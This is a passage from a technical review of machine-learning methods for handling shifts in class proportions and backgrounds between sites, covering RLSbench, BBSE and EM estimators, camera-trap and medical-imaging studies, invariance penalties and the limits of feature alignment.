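To handle changes in class proportions, the team added two steps that work with most adaptation methods. First, at each pass through the data, they sample the source so that every class is equally common, and do the same for the target using the network's predicted classes in place of the missing labels. Second, after training, they estimate the target's class proportions with a label-shift method and re-weight the classifier's probabilities. Because each of the k classes had a proportion of 1/k in the balanced training data, the weight for each class is k times its estimated target proportion.

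In the example with the brighter flash and 10 per cent coyotes, a truly balanced target sample would have a mean of 1.5, the amount the flash adds. Subtracting this mean brings the error rate back to 16 per cent. Re-weighting with the true proportions then lowers the error rate to 7 per cent, because the classifier requires stronger evidence before it labels an animal a coyote.

Balancing by predicted class is less effective. If a classifier flags 90 per cent of coyotes and 10 per cent of other animals at a site with 10 per cent coyotes, half the flagged pictures show coyotes, as do about 1 per cent of the rest. A sample with equal numbers from the two groups contains 26 per cent coyotes. Further rounds can increase this share if the predictions improve. With the brighter flash, however, the source-only classifier flags most of the other animals too, and the balanced sample contains only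 7 per cent coyotes, less than the site's 10 per cent.

According to *RLSbench*, balanced sampling and re-weighting together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same. Balanced sampling often helped every adaptation method. Re-weighting helped most under severe changes and could slightly reduce accuracy when the proportions had hardly changed, but its benefit also depended on the method.

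We should expect a small loss of this kind. At the drier site described earlier, half the animals were coyotes, as at the source, but BBSE estimated 28 per cent. Re-weighting with that estimate would correct for a change that had not happened, and the classifier would miss some coyotes as a result. When proportions have changed a lot, even an inaccurate estimate may be closer to the true proportions than the source proportions are.

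Ordinary alignment methods with the two steps did better than IW-DANN and IW-CDANN, which were designed for changing proportions. No method was best on every dataset. In the averages by data type in the team's slides, FixMatch with both steps did best on images, and CDANN with both steps did best on tabular data. A source-only classifier with re-weighted probabilities and no other adaptation did best on text.

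The gains are in overall accuracy. When the change is severe, re-weighting moves a classifier towards always naming the most common class, so its accuracy can rise by several points even if it gets no better at telling a coyote from a fox. The averages also include pairs with pure label shift, where re-weighting has a sound basis, so the gain at a site with new backgrounds may be smaller than the average.

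### Class proportions estimated from adapted networks

The benchmark measures how far the estimated class proportions are from the true ones by the ℓ1 error, Σ_y |π̂(y) − π(y)|, which ranges from 0 to 2. For the drier site, the error is |0.28 − 0.5| + |0.72 − 0.5| = 0.44. On image and tabular datasets, estimates from adapted networks often had smaller errors than estimates from source-only classifiers. The benchmark paper does not make this claim for text.

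The BBSE error, M_s⁻¹(M_t − M_s)π, shrinks if adaptation makes the network's error rates more similar at the two sites, even if the images still differ. It also shrinks if the adapted network separates the classes better.

But adaptation can also destroy the information that BBSE needs. Take the camera with the same flash and 10 per cent coyotes. P(x|y) has not changed, and BBSE with the source-only classifier returns exactly 10 per cent if there are enough pictures. After BN-adapt the classifier flags 96 per cent of coyotes and 42 per cent of other animals, or 47.5 per cent of all pictures. If BBSE still uses the error rates measured at the source, which were 84 and 16 per cent, it returns

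(0.475 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.46

BN-adapt has removed most of the difference in means that BBSE would have used to infer the smaller share of coyotes. An analyst should therefore compare the estimates before and after adaptation, though they can't tell from a disagreement alone which estimate is right.

In slides on the benchmark, team members Balakrishnan, Lipton and colleagues also give a bound on the error of BBSE with unlimited data:

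‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ k ‖w‖ κ TV(P_s(f(x)|y), P_t(f(x)|y))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, and κ is the condition number of the confusion matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. The bound depends on how much the outputs change within a class, so a new background that doesn't change the outputs adds nothing to it.

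At the drier site, the true-positive rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6, so TV is 0.3 for the class that changed most. With κ = 1.25 and half the animals coyotes at both sites, the bound on the error in the proportion of coyotes is about 37 percentage points. The actual error was 22 percentage points. The bound is a reasonable rough guide, but calculating it requires target labels because TV compares the outputs class by class.

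### Choosing a model without target labels

When the team used source data instead of labelled target data to decide when to stop training, they lost more accuracy as the change in class proportions became more severe. Accuracy on source data does not measure whether a method has begun to confuse classes at the new site.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested several scores for choosing settings without target labels by comparing them with true target accuracy over many methods and datasets. The best score, circular validation, adapts a classifier from source to target and labels the target with it, then adapts back and checks how many source labels it recovers. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.71. The correlation was 0.56 for re-weighted source accuracy and essentially zero for the entropy of the target predictions.

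Even the two best scores were imprecise guides to accuracy, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 when a score was close to 1. Some methods lost up to 10 per cent of their accuracy when Lalou and colleagues chose settings by the unsupervised scores instead of the target labels. A published gain of a few points may not hold at a new site if it depends on settings chosen with information that the site lacks.

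### Changes in appearance that the benchmark covers

*RLSbench* controls class proportions in fine steps, but it has no similar control over backgrounds. The change in P(x|y) depends on which pair of datasets is chosen.

Four of the image datasets, Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26, come from the BREEDS collection. They keep the same broad classes in the source and target but change the subclasses. For example, the source's dogs might be terriers and spaniels, and the target's might be poodles. This changes the semantic features, so p(c|y) is not stable. Office-Home and DomainNet change the type of picture, for example from photographs to clip art. FMoW contains satellite images, which the benchmark splits by time.

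Only Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides, has a clean split between sites, and the team describes its shift as relatively benign. With two classes and a few hospitals, it is a narrow basis for conclusions about medical imaging. On the benchmark's code page, the team recommends five datasets for users with limited computing resources: CIFAR-10, Entity13, Living17, VisDA and Retiring Adults. The team found that these five capture the main findings and failures, but none contains medical images or camera-trap pictures.

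No setting controls how strongly background and class are associated either, although this association strongly affected BBSE and MLLS in the two-cue example. An average over existing pairs of datasets can't distinguish targets where the background is unrelated to the class from targets where it is strongly misleading. The limit ε can't either, because it restricts only how far P(x|y) changes, not whether the change alters the evidence for a class.

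*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) alters test pictures artificially to control the size of the change. According to the paper, CIFAR-10 and a later test set for it, CIFAR-10.1, may not be close enough to satisfy a small ε. Altering the pictures is an improvement for studying gradual changes in image quality. But if the same alterations apply to every class, they do not create a spurious correlation with the background.

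### Simpler adaptation methods

*RLSbench* mostly uses standard image networks such as ResNet-50, which are small by current standards. One alternative is to freeze a network trained on other data and adapt only a simple classifier that uses its features. Lalou and colleagues tested 20 methods on these kinds of features or on raw tabular data, across 51 pairs of real datasets and four simulated shifts.

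The simulations change one thing at a time, so they show how a method for one problem behaves when it faces the other. The real pairs include images, text, tabular data and recordings of brain activity. The table gives accuracies on two of the simulations and the average rank on the real pairs, where lower is better:

| Classifier | Proportions change | P(x\|y) changes | Average rank on real data |
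|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.85 | 0.66 | 10.66 |
| MMDTarS | 0.86 | 0.64 | 10.81 |
| EntOT | 0.60 | 0.82 | 9.40 |
| CORAL | 0.70 | 0.76 | 5.08 |
| LinOT | 0.73 | 0.76 | 4.06 |
| Trained on target labels | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.55 |

MMDTarS re-weights the source examples under the label-shift assumption, while EntOT moves them so that, as a whole, they match the target examples. When P(x|y) changes, EntOT does as well as a classifier trained on labelled target data. It loses 25 points when only the class proportions change, because matching the two sets as a whole then moves some source examples to the wrong class.

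CORAL and LinOT make simpler, linear adjustments. Lalou and colleagues recommend them as safe choices when the type of shift is unknown, and their good average ranks on the datasets tested support this. However, their accuracy also fell by 12 to 15 points in the simulation where only the class proportions changed. A linear adjustment could still reduce accuracy between hospitals whose disease rates differ as much as those in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues.

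On the real data, re-weighting methods mostly performed about as well as the source-only classifier. Lalou and colleagues think this may be because some target examples had no counterpart in the source data, and re-weighting cannot create one.

### Large pretrained models at real camera traps

Since 2025, researchers have begun to study similar problems with much larger pretrained models. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026), for instance, applies label-shift correction to CLIP, a model capable of zero-shot classification, which means it can classify pictures from the names of the classes without training on labelled examples for the task.

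*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on natural, rather than simulated, changes. The study followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. It divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days and used earlier periods to prepare a classifier for the next. Species proportions and backgrounds both changed with the seasons and the weather.

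Here, unlike in *RLSbench*, the camera stays in the same place and the researchers have labels for the earlier periods. Adaptation should therefore be easier than at a new camera with no labels.

Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text that can name more than 800,000 species. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. Without further training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each species) was above 90 per cent at 161 cameras and between 50 and 80 per cent at 162 others.

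The researchers then trained the model further on all the labelled pictures from earlier periods. On 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of initial accuracies, this ordinary training lowered average accuracy from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. Accuracy fell at every camera, although the model had received correct labels from the same place.

Changing conditions only partly explain the poor results. When Jeon and colleagues trained the model on labelled pictures from all periods, including the ones they tested on, it still did worse at 214 of the 546 cameras than it did without this training. They attribute much of this to the small number of pictures of rare species in the training data. At an average camera, the two most common classes made up about 71 per cent of the pictures.

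They got better results by changing only a small number of added weights and by balancing the classes in the training loss. With n_y training pictures of class y and a network score η_y, the loss uses the probability

n_y exp(η_y) / Σ_j n_j exp(η_j)

during training and leaves out the counts when classifying new pictures. This is closely related to the first step of the *RLSbench* remedy. The counts absorb the training proportions, so the scores themselves correspond to equally common classes. One could then re-weight them with the proportions expected in the next period.

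On the same 20 cameras, this raised average accuracy to 82.2 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent without further training and 90.4 per cent for a model trained in the same way on all periods. Jeon and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but their figures show lower accuracy than without further training at five cameras, most of which had high initial accuracy.

The second model also had more training pictures, so the gap between 82.2 and 90.4 does not isolate the harm from changing conditions. The study also does not measure the value of re-weighting to natural proportions, because its test sets contain equal numbers of each species. Its strongest evidence is that adapting can make a model worse. At eight cameras followed for more than a year, a model given the improved training on only the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1 per cent on later pictures, compared with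 76.2 for a model with no site-specific training.

Other datasets could be used for a test between sites. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) studies iWildCam, as well as chest X-rays and retinal photographs in which both equipment and disease rates differ between datasets, but it does not separate the effects of the two changes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) comes closer by testing on new iWildCam cameras twice, once with the original class proportions and once with proportions changed using a Dirichlet distribution. A comparison of adaptation methods could use the same design if it also measured how strongly each camera's backgrounds were associated with particular species.

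## How wrong do estimates of class proportions become?

An ecologist monitoring a reef or a health agency tracking a disease may need only the class proportions, not a label for each picture. Estimating these proportions is called quantification. The bias calculations so far used invented error rates. Experiments with product reviews and images show how large the errors become on real data, although most of these experiments simulate the shift.

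### Six estimators on product reviews

González and colleagues compared six estimators on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They counted reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative. Product category corresponds to the background. In each trial, they trained a simple classifier on the words of 5,000 reviews, then used the estimators to estimate the share of positive reviews in a test sample, usually of 500.

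The reviews are real, but the researchers chose the mix in every sample, so the shifts are simulated. Category is a non-semantic feature here because it does not determine whether a review is favourable. It is still related to the content, since people praise novels and headphones in different words.

Two of the estimators make no correction. One counts the reviews that the classifier labels positive, and the other averages the classifier's probabilities. The remaining four are BBSE, a version of BBSE that uses probabilities, the EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues, and a histogram method called DyS. DyS finds the mixture of positive and negative source reviews whose classifier scores best match those in the test sample.

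The errors below are average absolute errors in percentage points. With two classes, the ℓ1 error in *RLSbench* is twice as large.

### When only the class proportions change

EM did best under pure label shift, with an average error below 5 points even when the training reviews were nearly all of one class and the test reviews all of the other. In that case the plain count was wrong by 74 points. When the share of positive reviews changed by 50 points, the plain count was wrong by about 17 points, BBSE by 9 and EM by less than 3.

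A few very bad estimates worsen BBSE's average. They occurred when only 2 per cent of the training reviews belonged to one of the classes. In 46 of BBSE's 100 worst cases, the true-positive and false-positive rates differed by less than 5 percentage points, so BBSE was dividing by a number close to zero. González and colleagues say that BBSE would have done about as well as DyS without the extreme cases.

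### A new mix of categories in both classes

In what González and colleagues call *global covariate shift*, the mix of categories changes equally in both classes. In the most extreme trials, all the training reviews are about one category and all the test reviews about the other. With g for the category,

P(x|y) = Σ_g P(x|y,g) p(g|y)

and the experiment changes p(g|y), so P(x|y) changes for positive and negative reviews alike.

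In the "pure" version the share of positive reviews stays the same, and in the "mixed" version it changes too. González and colleagues treat P(y|x) as fixed in both, but this can't be exactly true of the mixed version, because they change the share of positive reviews within each category.

The table shows errors for classifiers trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews:

| Training → test | Positive in test (%) | Plain count | Average probability | BBSE | BBSE with probabilities | DyS | EM |
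|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 50 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Same mix | 75 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics → books | 25 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Electronics → books | 50 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Electronics → books | 75 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| Books → electronics | 25 | 19.4 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 12.4 |

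EM is the most accurate method under pure label shift (the second row) and the least accurate in every test from electronics to books. In the last row it is the most accurate again, but still wrong by 12 points.

The bias formula for BBSE accounts for its errors here. If the plain count is about right in the first row and too low in the second, the classifier's true-positive rate is about 86 per cent and its false-positive rate about 14. The counts for books at 50 and 75 per cent suggest that a classifier trained on electronics recognises only about 65 per cent of favourable book reviews, with the false-positive rate unchanged. When half the book reviews are positive, it therefore flags 39.3 per cent, and BBSE returns

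(0.393 − 0.136) / (0.864 − 0.136) = 0.353

This is 14.7 points too low, the same as the measured error. The reconstruction assumes that all errors in a row go in the same direction and that both methods use the same classifier, although González and colleagues tuned a separate one for each method. It also reproduces BBSE's errors on books at 25 and 75 per cent to within about 0.1 points.

The plain count does well on books when 25 per cent of reviews are positive, because two errors offset each other. When positive reviews are rare, false positives outnumber missed positives and push the count up. On books, the classifier fails to recognise some positive reviews, which brings the count back down.

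EM does badly on books because it repeats a step that the average-probability method takes only once. If EM starts from the source proportions, its first estimate is the average probability, which is about 6.5 points too low when half the book reviews are positive. EM then lowers every review's probability of being positive to reflect this lower proportion, and averages again. Under label shift, this repetition corrects the first estimate's bias towards the training proportions. On books, the first estimate is low because of unfamiliar words, and repetition increases the error to 20 points.

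The average-probability method does best in this case largely because the training share happened to match the true share. If the true share changes to 75 per cent while the categories stay the same, the method's error is 9.8 points, the largest in that row.

### Smaller changes in the mix

The corrections are much more accurate when the mix changes less. When the share of books was 50 points higher in the test data than in the training data, EM's error was 3.0 points if half the test reviews were positive and 3.1 if three quarters were. The average-probability method's errors were 1.4 and 11.3 points. EM is the safer choice here unless there is good reason to believe that class proportions have hardly changed.

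The errors also fall sharply once the training data include some reviews of the new category. With half the test reviews positive, EM's error was 20.0 points when the share of books rose from 0 to 100 per cent, but 11.0 points when it rose by 90 points. In half of the 90-point trials the training data had no book reviews, and EM probably did nearly as badly as in the 0-to-100 trials. The other half had 500 book reviews in training, so their errors must have been much smaller to bring the average down to 11. This fits the distinction between re-mixed and unseen backgrounds, although these book reviews were labelled, and a new site would not supply labels.

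### A new mix of categories in one class

*Local covariate shift* changes the mix of categories in only one class. In training, books account for two thirds of the positive reviews and one third of the negative ones. González and colleagues varied the share of positive reviews in the test set by adding or removing only positive book reviews, so the mix of negative reviews stayed the same. Books account for none of the positive reviews when 25 per cent of the test set is positive, and for 89 per cent of them when 75 per cent is positive.

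P(x|y) therefore changes for positive reviews only, and the association between category and label changes with it. Two thirds of the book reviews in training are positive, but none of the book reviews are positive in the test sample with the fewest positive reviews. An ambiguous book review cannot have the same probability of being positive in both, although González and colleagues assume that P(y|x) stays roughly the same.

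Their plots show that the errors of the four correction methods increased compared with pure label shift of the same size, while those of the plain count and the average probability fell. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose the classifier recognises 90 per cent of positive book reviews and 75 per cent of positive electronics reviews, which gives an overall rate of 85 per cent in training, and wrongly flags 15 per cent of negative reviews. In a test where 25 per cent of the reviews are positive:

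| Positive reviews in test | True-positive rate (%) | Plain count (%) | BBSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 85 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| Electronics only | 75 | 30.0 | 21.4 |

The plain count is too high in both rows, and missing more positive reviews brings it closer to 25 per cent. BBSE has already removed the overcount that those missed reviews would have offset, so its estimate is too low. BBSE is still more accurate than the plain count in this example, but it would not be if the true-positive rate fell further.

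### A change in what the label means

González and colleagues also simulated *concept shift* by changing how many stars a review needed to count as positive. This is a semantic change because it redefines the class. They used equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, so the text of the reviews had the same distribution in the training and test sets.

An estimator given only this text cannot detect the change. If positive means two stars or more in training but five stars in the test, 80 per cent of the training reviews are positive, and any sensible method will estimate 80 per cent for the test sample too, although the true figure is 20 per cent. All six methods became less accurate as the difference between the definitions grew. Mount Sinai's looser labels for pneumonia were a milder form of this problem.

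### Blurred images

*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* tests a variant of maximum likelihood on small images with simulated, non-semantic changes. In the milder setting, the researchers applied a slight blur and changed the brightness by up to 10 per cent, with a probability of 30 per cent. In the stronger setting, they used more blur and brightness changes of up to 20 per cent, with a probability of 50 per cent. They also drew new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution.

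The variant adds a penalty for overconfident predictions during classifier training, then estimates the class ratios as MLLS does. It had lower error than the earlier maximum-likelihood methods in both settings. The results appear only as plots of the squared error in the class ratios, so they are hard to compare with the errors on product reviews.

The image changes were mild and had no link to the class. At the weakest blur value, 0.1, each pixel keeps practically all of its original value, and at 0.5, the strongest in the milder setting, it keeps about 62 per cent. The experiment shows that better calibration can help when image quality varies a little, but the paper says that relaxed label shift still lacks strong empirical support in practice.

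### When wrong proportions lead to wrong diagnoses

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, examined what happens after the class proportions have been obtained. They trained networks for 30 medical imaging tasks, with image types including X-ray, endoscopy and microscopy. They then simulated new disease rates by sampling from held-out data, making the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest. P(x|y) stayed fixed, so the study involved no non-semantic change.

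Their workflow recalibrates the classifier for the new proportions, which reduced its errors by an average of 25 per cent. The benefit remained when the researchers supplied slightly wrong proportions.

An error as large as EM's on book reviews would matter more. Suppose the true share is 50 per cent, as in the training data, and a hospital re-weights the classifier's predictions with an estimate of 30 per cent. Every patient with a predicted probability between 50 and 70 per cent then moves from positive to negative.

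Godau and colleagues also suggest taking the class proportions from medical records or epidemiological research. These figures don't depend on how the new scanner's images look, so a change in P(x|y) can't bias them. But the way they adjust the classifier still assumes that P(x|y) is fixed, and a published rate may not match the rate among patients whom doctors send for a scan.

### Corals and plankton

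In *Quantification in-the-wild* (2015), Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues tested the methods on natural changes in two marine surveys. One survey monitors plankton at a single offshore tower near Martha's Vineyard in Massachusetts. They trained a network on 3.3 million images from 2006 to 2013 and estimated the proportions of 33 classes in 21 randomly chosen hours of 2014. The instrument and location stayed the same, and most of the change was in class proportions.

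The other survey consists of photographs of Caribbean coral reefs. The network was trained on about 325,000 small image patches, and the task was to estimate the proportions of 32 classes at 15 other locations. The network's AUC for individual classes varied widely between locations, a sign that P(x|y) had changed as well.

On plankton, both EM and the confusion-matrix correction reduced the error considerably. EM reduced it to 4.7 per cent, measured as half the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. On corals, both corrections gave worse estimates than a plain count.

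Beijbom and colleagues attribute the failure on corals to the change in P(x|y), which is plausible, but the coral and plankton surveys also differ in other ways. The coral classes were harder to tell apart, and each coral location supplied about 1,500 patches, compared with some 14,000 images for each hour of plankton. Both differences increase the sampling noise that a correction magnifies. The study also doesn't separate non-semantic changes, such as those in water and light, from semantic ones, such as differences in the corals themselves. Its network, AlexNet, is far weaker than current ones, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to what an ecologist would get today.

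Semantic changes are likely in plankton counts too. González and colleagues point out that ecologists often group many species into one broad class, and that this class may grow because a single species has multiplied, much as in their experiment with positive book reviews.

*Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) also tries adjusted counts on lake plankton, where more than the class proportions changes. The method is attractive because a laboratory can keep its classifier and correct only the totals. The paper warns that the error rates used for the adjustment may be out of date, and it cites earlier plankton work in which such corrections improved little on a plain count.

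A small labelled sample from the new site avoids the assumption. If an ecologist picks images at random and identifies them by hand, the proportions in the sample are unbiased however much P(x|y) has changed. Beijbom and colleagues calculated that matching EM this way on plankton would take about 150 labelled images per estimate. When they instead trained the network further on 25 labelled images, the error was 4.1 per cent, and with 50 it was 3.7 per cent. This approach also worked well on corals, where both corrections had failed.

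## Does removing the background from the representation help?

If labelling images at every new site is impractical, an alternative is to train the classifier so that its error rates don't depend on the background. BBSE needs only the confusion matrix to stay the same, so P(x|y) could then change without biasing the estimate.

### Why equal error rates on every background are enough

Let f be the classifier's output for a picture. Suppose that at the source f is independent of the background b once the class is known, so that coyotes get the same spread of scores on grass as on scrub. Then

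p_t(f|y) = Σ_b p_t(f|y,b) p_t(b|y)

p_t(f|y) = Σ_b p_s(f|y,b) p_t(b|y)   ← uses fixed p(f|y,b)

p_t(f|y) = p_s(f|y) Σ_b p_t(b|y) = p_s(f|y)   ← uses independence

The shares of the backgrounds add up to 1, so their mix doesn't affect the confusion matrix, which is therefore the same at both sites. This makes BBSE correct again, and MLLS too if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

The second line requires pictures of a given class on a given background to get the same scores at both sites. This fails if the coyotes look different at the new site, or if the grass there is a different kind. The third line requires every pairing of class and background at the target to occur at the source too, because independence on grass and scrub doesn't guarantee independence on snow. The argument therefore covers changes in how often each background appears with each class, but not new backgrounds.

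At the drier site described earlier, half the animals were coyotes, but BBSE estimated 28 per cent because the classifier missed most coyotes on scrub. Suppose a new classifier flags 80 per cent of coyotes and 15 per cent of other animals on both kinds of ground. It flags 47.5 per cent of the pictures at the drier site, and BBSE returns (0.475 − 0.15)/0.65 = 0.5, the true proportion. Its accuracy at the source is 82.5 per cent, below the old classifier's 90 per cent.

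The independence has to hold within each class, not overall. In the two-cue example, coyotes make up 90 per cent of the source pictures with grass and 10 per cent of those with scrub. A perfect classifier would label those same shares as coyotes, so its predictions would depend on the ground overall but not within either class. Requiring coyote predictions to be equally common on grass and scrub would therefore exclude the perfect classifier.

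A classifier that gives every picture the same score also satisfies the condition, but BBSE cannot use it, because BBSE divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which would be zero. Similarly, if training halves the effect of the background on the error rates but also halves this difference, the bias stays the same.

### Balancing classes and backgrounds

One way to approach independence is to weight the source pictures so that the background no longer predicts the class. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each picture the weight

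u(y,b) = p_s(y) p_s(b) / p_s(y,b)

In the two-cue example, a coyote on grass gets a weight of 0.56 and a coyote on scrub gets a weight of 5. After weighting, each background is equally common in both classes, so the best classifier uses only the animal's shape. Zech and colleagues did something similar with real hospitals. They made pneumonia equally common at both training sites, and their classifier then did better at a third site.

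The weights add noise because a few rare pictures get very large weights. Here, 1,000 weighted pictures provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. The method also requires every combination of class and background to occur in the source. If the source has no pictures of coyotes on scrub, for example, there are none to reweight.

To reduce the noise, Makar and colleagues add a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference between two groups' averages of any function in a chosen set, and if the set is rich enough, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The penalty compares the network's features for weighted pictures on one background with those on the other. Makar and colleagues show that weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, and that the penalty without the weights gives a biased classifier. If the MMD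 is at most τ and the features determine the class exactly, the expected loss at any target in their model exceeds the loss on balanced data by less than 2τ.

Their targets have the same class proportions as the source and differ only in the link between class and background. The derivation above doesn't involve p(y), so a classifier that satisfies its conditions can also be used where the proportions change.

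However, Makar and colleagues' penalty applies to overall dependence on the background in the weighted data, not to dependence within each class. If the two classes are equally common on each ground, a classifier could flag 90 per cent of coyotes and 10 per cent of other animals on grass, but 70 and 30 per cent on scrub. It would flag half the pictures on each ground, so its predictions would be independent of the ground overall, but its true-positive rate would still change with the mix of grounds. This can't happen if the features determine the class exactly, as the bound assumes.

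### Penalising dependence within each class

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, penalise the dependence within each class directly. With two classes and two backgrounds, they add to the training loss a multiple of

MMD(f | y=0, b=0 and f | y=0, b=1) + MMD(f | y=1, b=0 and f | y=1, b=1)

They want more than independence: the prediction for each example should stay the same if only b changes, as if the same coyote were photographed on scrub instead of grass. Ordinary data contain no such pairs, so the researchers derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet in the available data. If the label causes the input, the classifier's predictions must be independent of b within each class. If the input causes the label and b shares an unobserved cause with the label, the predictions must be independent of b overall.

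Anyone choosing a penalty therefore has to decide first which way causation runs. Veitch and colleagues tested the choice with BERT, a pretrained language network, on Amazon reviews. In one experiment they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a random signal, which agreed with the label in 30 per cent of the training reviews. When they reversed the signal in test reviews, the predicted label changed for 1.4 per cent of them with the within-class penalty and 2.8 per cent with the best setting of the overall penalty. The overall penalty also greatly reduced accuracy when it was strong enough to make predictions stable.

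In a second experiment, the label was whether a product had the tag "Clothing", and sentiment took the place of the background. The text depends on the product, so here the label causes the input. Swapping positive and negative adjectives changed the predictions more with the overall penalty than with no penalty. The within-class penalty made the classifier more accurate when the association between sentiment and label changed, and somewhat less accurate when it stayed the same as in training.

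A third experiment used pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second contradicts the first. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "not". The within-class penalty raised accuracy in the worst group, which is the combination of label and negation with the lowest accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

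Both penalties need a background label, or at least a proxy for one, for each training example. The camera's identity is always on record and could serve as the proxy, but Veitch and colleagues assume that every value of b occurs in the training data. With camera identity as b, that assumption fails when the model is used on a new camera.

For images, the nuisance can sometimes come from the image itself. Puli (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, uses the parts of a chest X-ray outside the lungs as the nuisance. The method, nuisance-randomised distillation, first constructs a distribution in which the nuisance and the label are independent. It then looks for the features most informative about the label, among those that leave the label and nuisance independent once the features are known. This condition excludes, for example,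 a feature that records only whether the animal and the ground match, because anyone who knows that feature can work out the animal from the ground. The method produced classifiers that could predict pneumonia despite strong spurious correlations. It needs no separate background labels for this task, but someone still has to decide that the area outside the lungs is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The missing pairs have become easier to produce for text. Veitch and colleagues noted in 2021 that altered copies of a text were often hard to obtain. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has a language model rewrite each text, changing only the parts that express the shortcut. In its example, the label is a person's occupation and the shortcut is gender, which shows in names and pronouns. The method requires knowing the shortcut and all its possible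 values in advance, and the rewriting must not change the description of the job.

### Aligning source and target features

These methods use no data from the new site, whereas alignment methods such as DANN train on its unlabelled images. Alignment methods therefore need no background labels and can adjust to backgrounds that the source data lacks.

If DANN succeeds completely, its features g(x) have the same distribution at both sites, p_s(g(x)) = p_t(g(x)), and any classifier that uses them predicts each class at the same rate at both sites. A classifier that makes no errors at a source with 50 per cent coyotes must therefore label half the target pictures "coyote" as well. If only 10 per cent of the target pictures show coyotes, it misclassifies at least 40 per cent of the target pictures, however many pictures were available for training.

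The problem remains even if the source classifier is less accurate. With two classes and exactly matched features, the error rates at the two sites must add up to at least the change in the proportion of coyotes, which is 40 percentage points here. A classifier with a 10 per cent error rate at the source therefore has an error rate of at least 30 per cent at the target.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general bound that also covers partial alignment:

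ε_s + ε_t ≥ ½ [d(p_s(y), p_t(y)) − d(p_s(g(x)), p_t(g(x)))]²

where ε_s and ε_t are the error rates at the two sites and d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when the class proportions differ by at least as much as the features do. Closer alignment makes the second distance smaller and the lower bound on the errors larger. Zhao and colleagues show that using a separate feature extractor for each site doesn't avoid it.

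The bound is loose. In the coyote example it guarantees only that the target error is at least 7 per cent, while the direct count gives 40. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the tightest possible, and give an example in which the class proportions are the same at both sites. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A single rule, "class 1 from −½ to 1½", is correct at both sites. Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values aligns them perfectly, but class 1 is then the upper half at the source and the lower half at the target. Every classifier that uses the aligned values has source and target error rates that add up to 100 per cent, although the bound is zero. So even when class proportions are equal, alignment may not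 match coyotes with coyotes.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three sets of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy at the target rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The networks were small, but the falling accuracy is consistent with the failures of alignment in *RLSbench*.

### Generalised label shift

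The error in the coyote example comes from matching the target to a source with the wrong class proportions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, therefore match features within each class. Their assumption, generalised label shift, is that some representation g satisfies

P_s(g(x)|y) = P_t(g(x)|y) for every class y

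Ordinary label shift is the special case in which g(x) is the whole image. A classifier that uses only g(x) has the same confusion matrix at both sites, so BBSE's formula w = C⁻¹μ holds again. When the mix of backgrounds changes between sites, one way to satisfy the assumption is to use a classifier whose output is independent of the background within each class.

The target has no labels, so the researchers can't compare the features class by class. Instead they use a consequence of the assumption:

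p_t(g(x)) = Σ_y w(y) p_s(g(x),y)

The target features should match the source features after re-weighting each source class by its ratio w(y). With the correct weights, coyotes make up 10 per cent of the re-weighted source in the example, and perfect alignment no longer forces any errors.

However, estimating the weights requires good features, and learning the features requires the weights. The algorithm alternates between the two:

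1. Start with every weight equal to 1.
2. Train the features so that a second network cannot tell the target from the weighted source, and train the classifier with all source classes counting equally.
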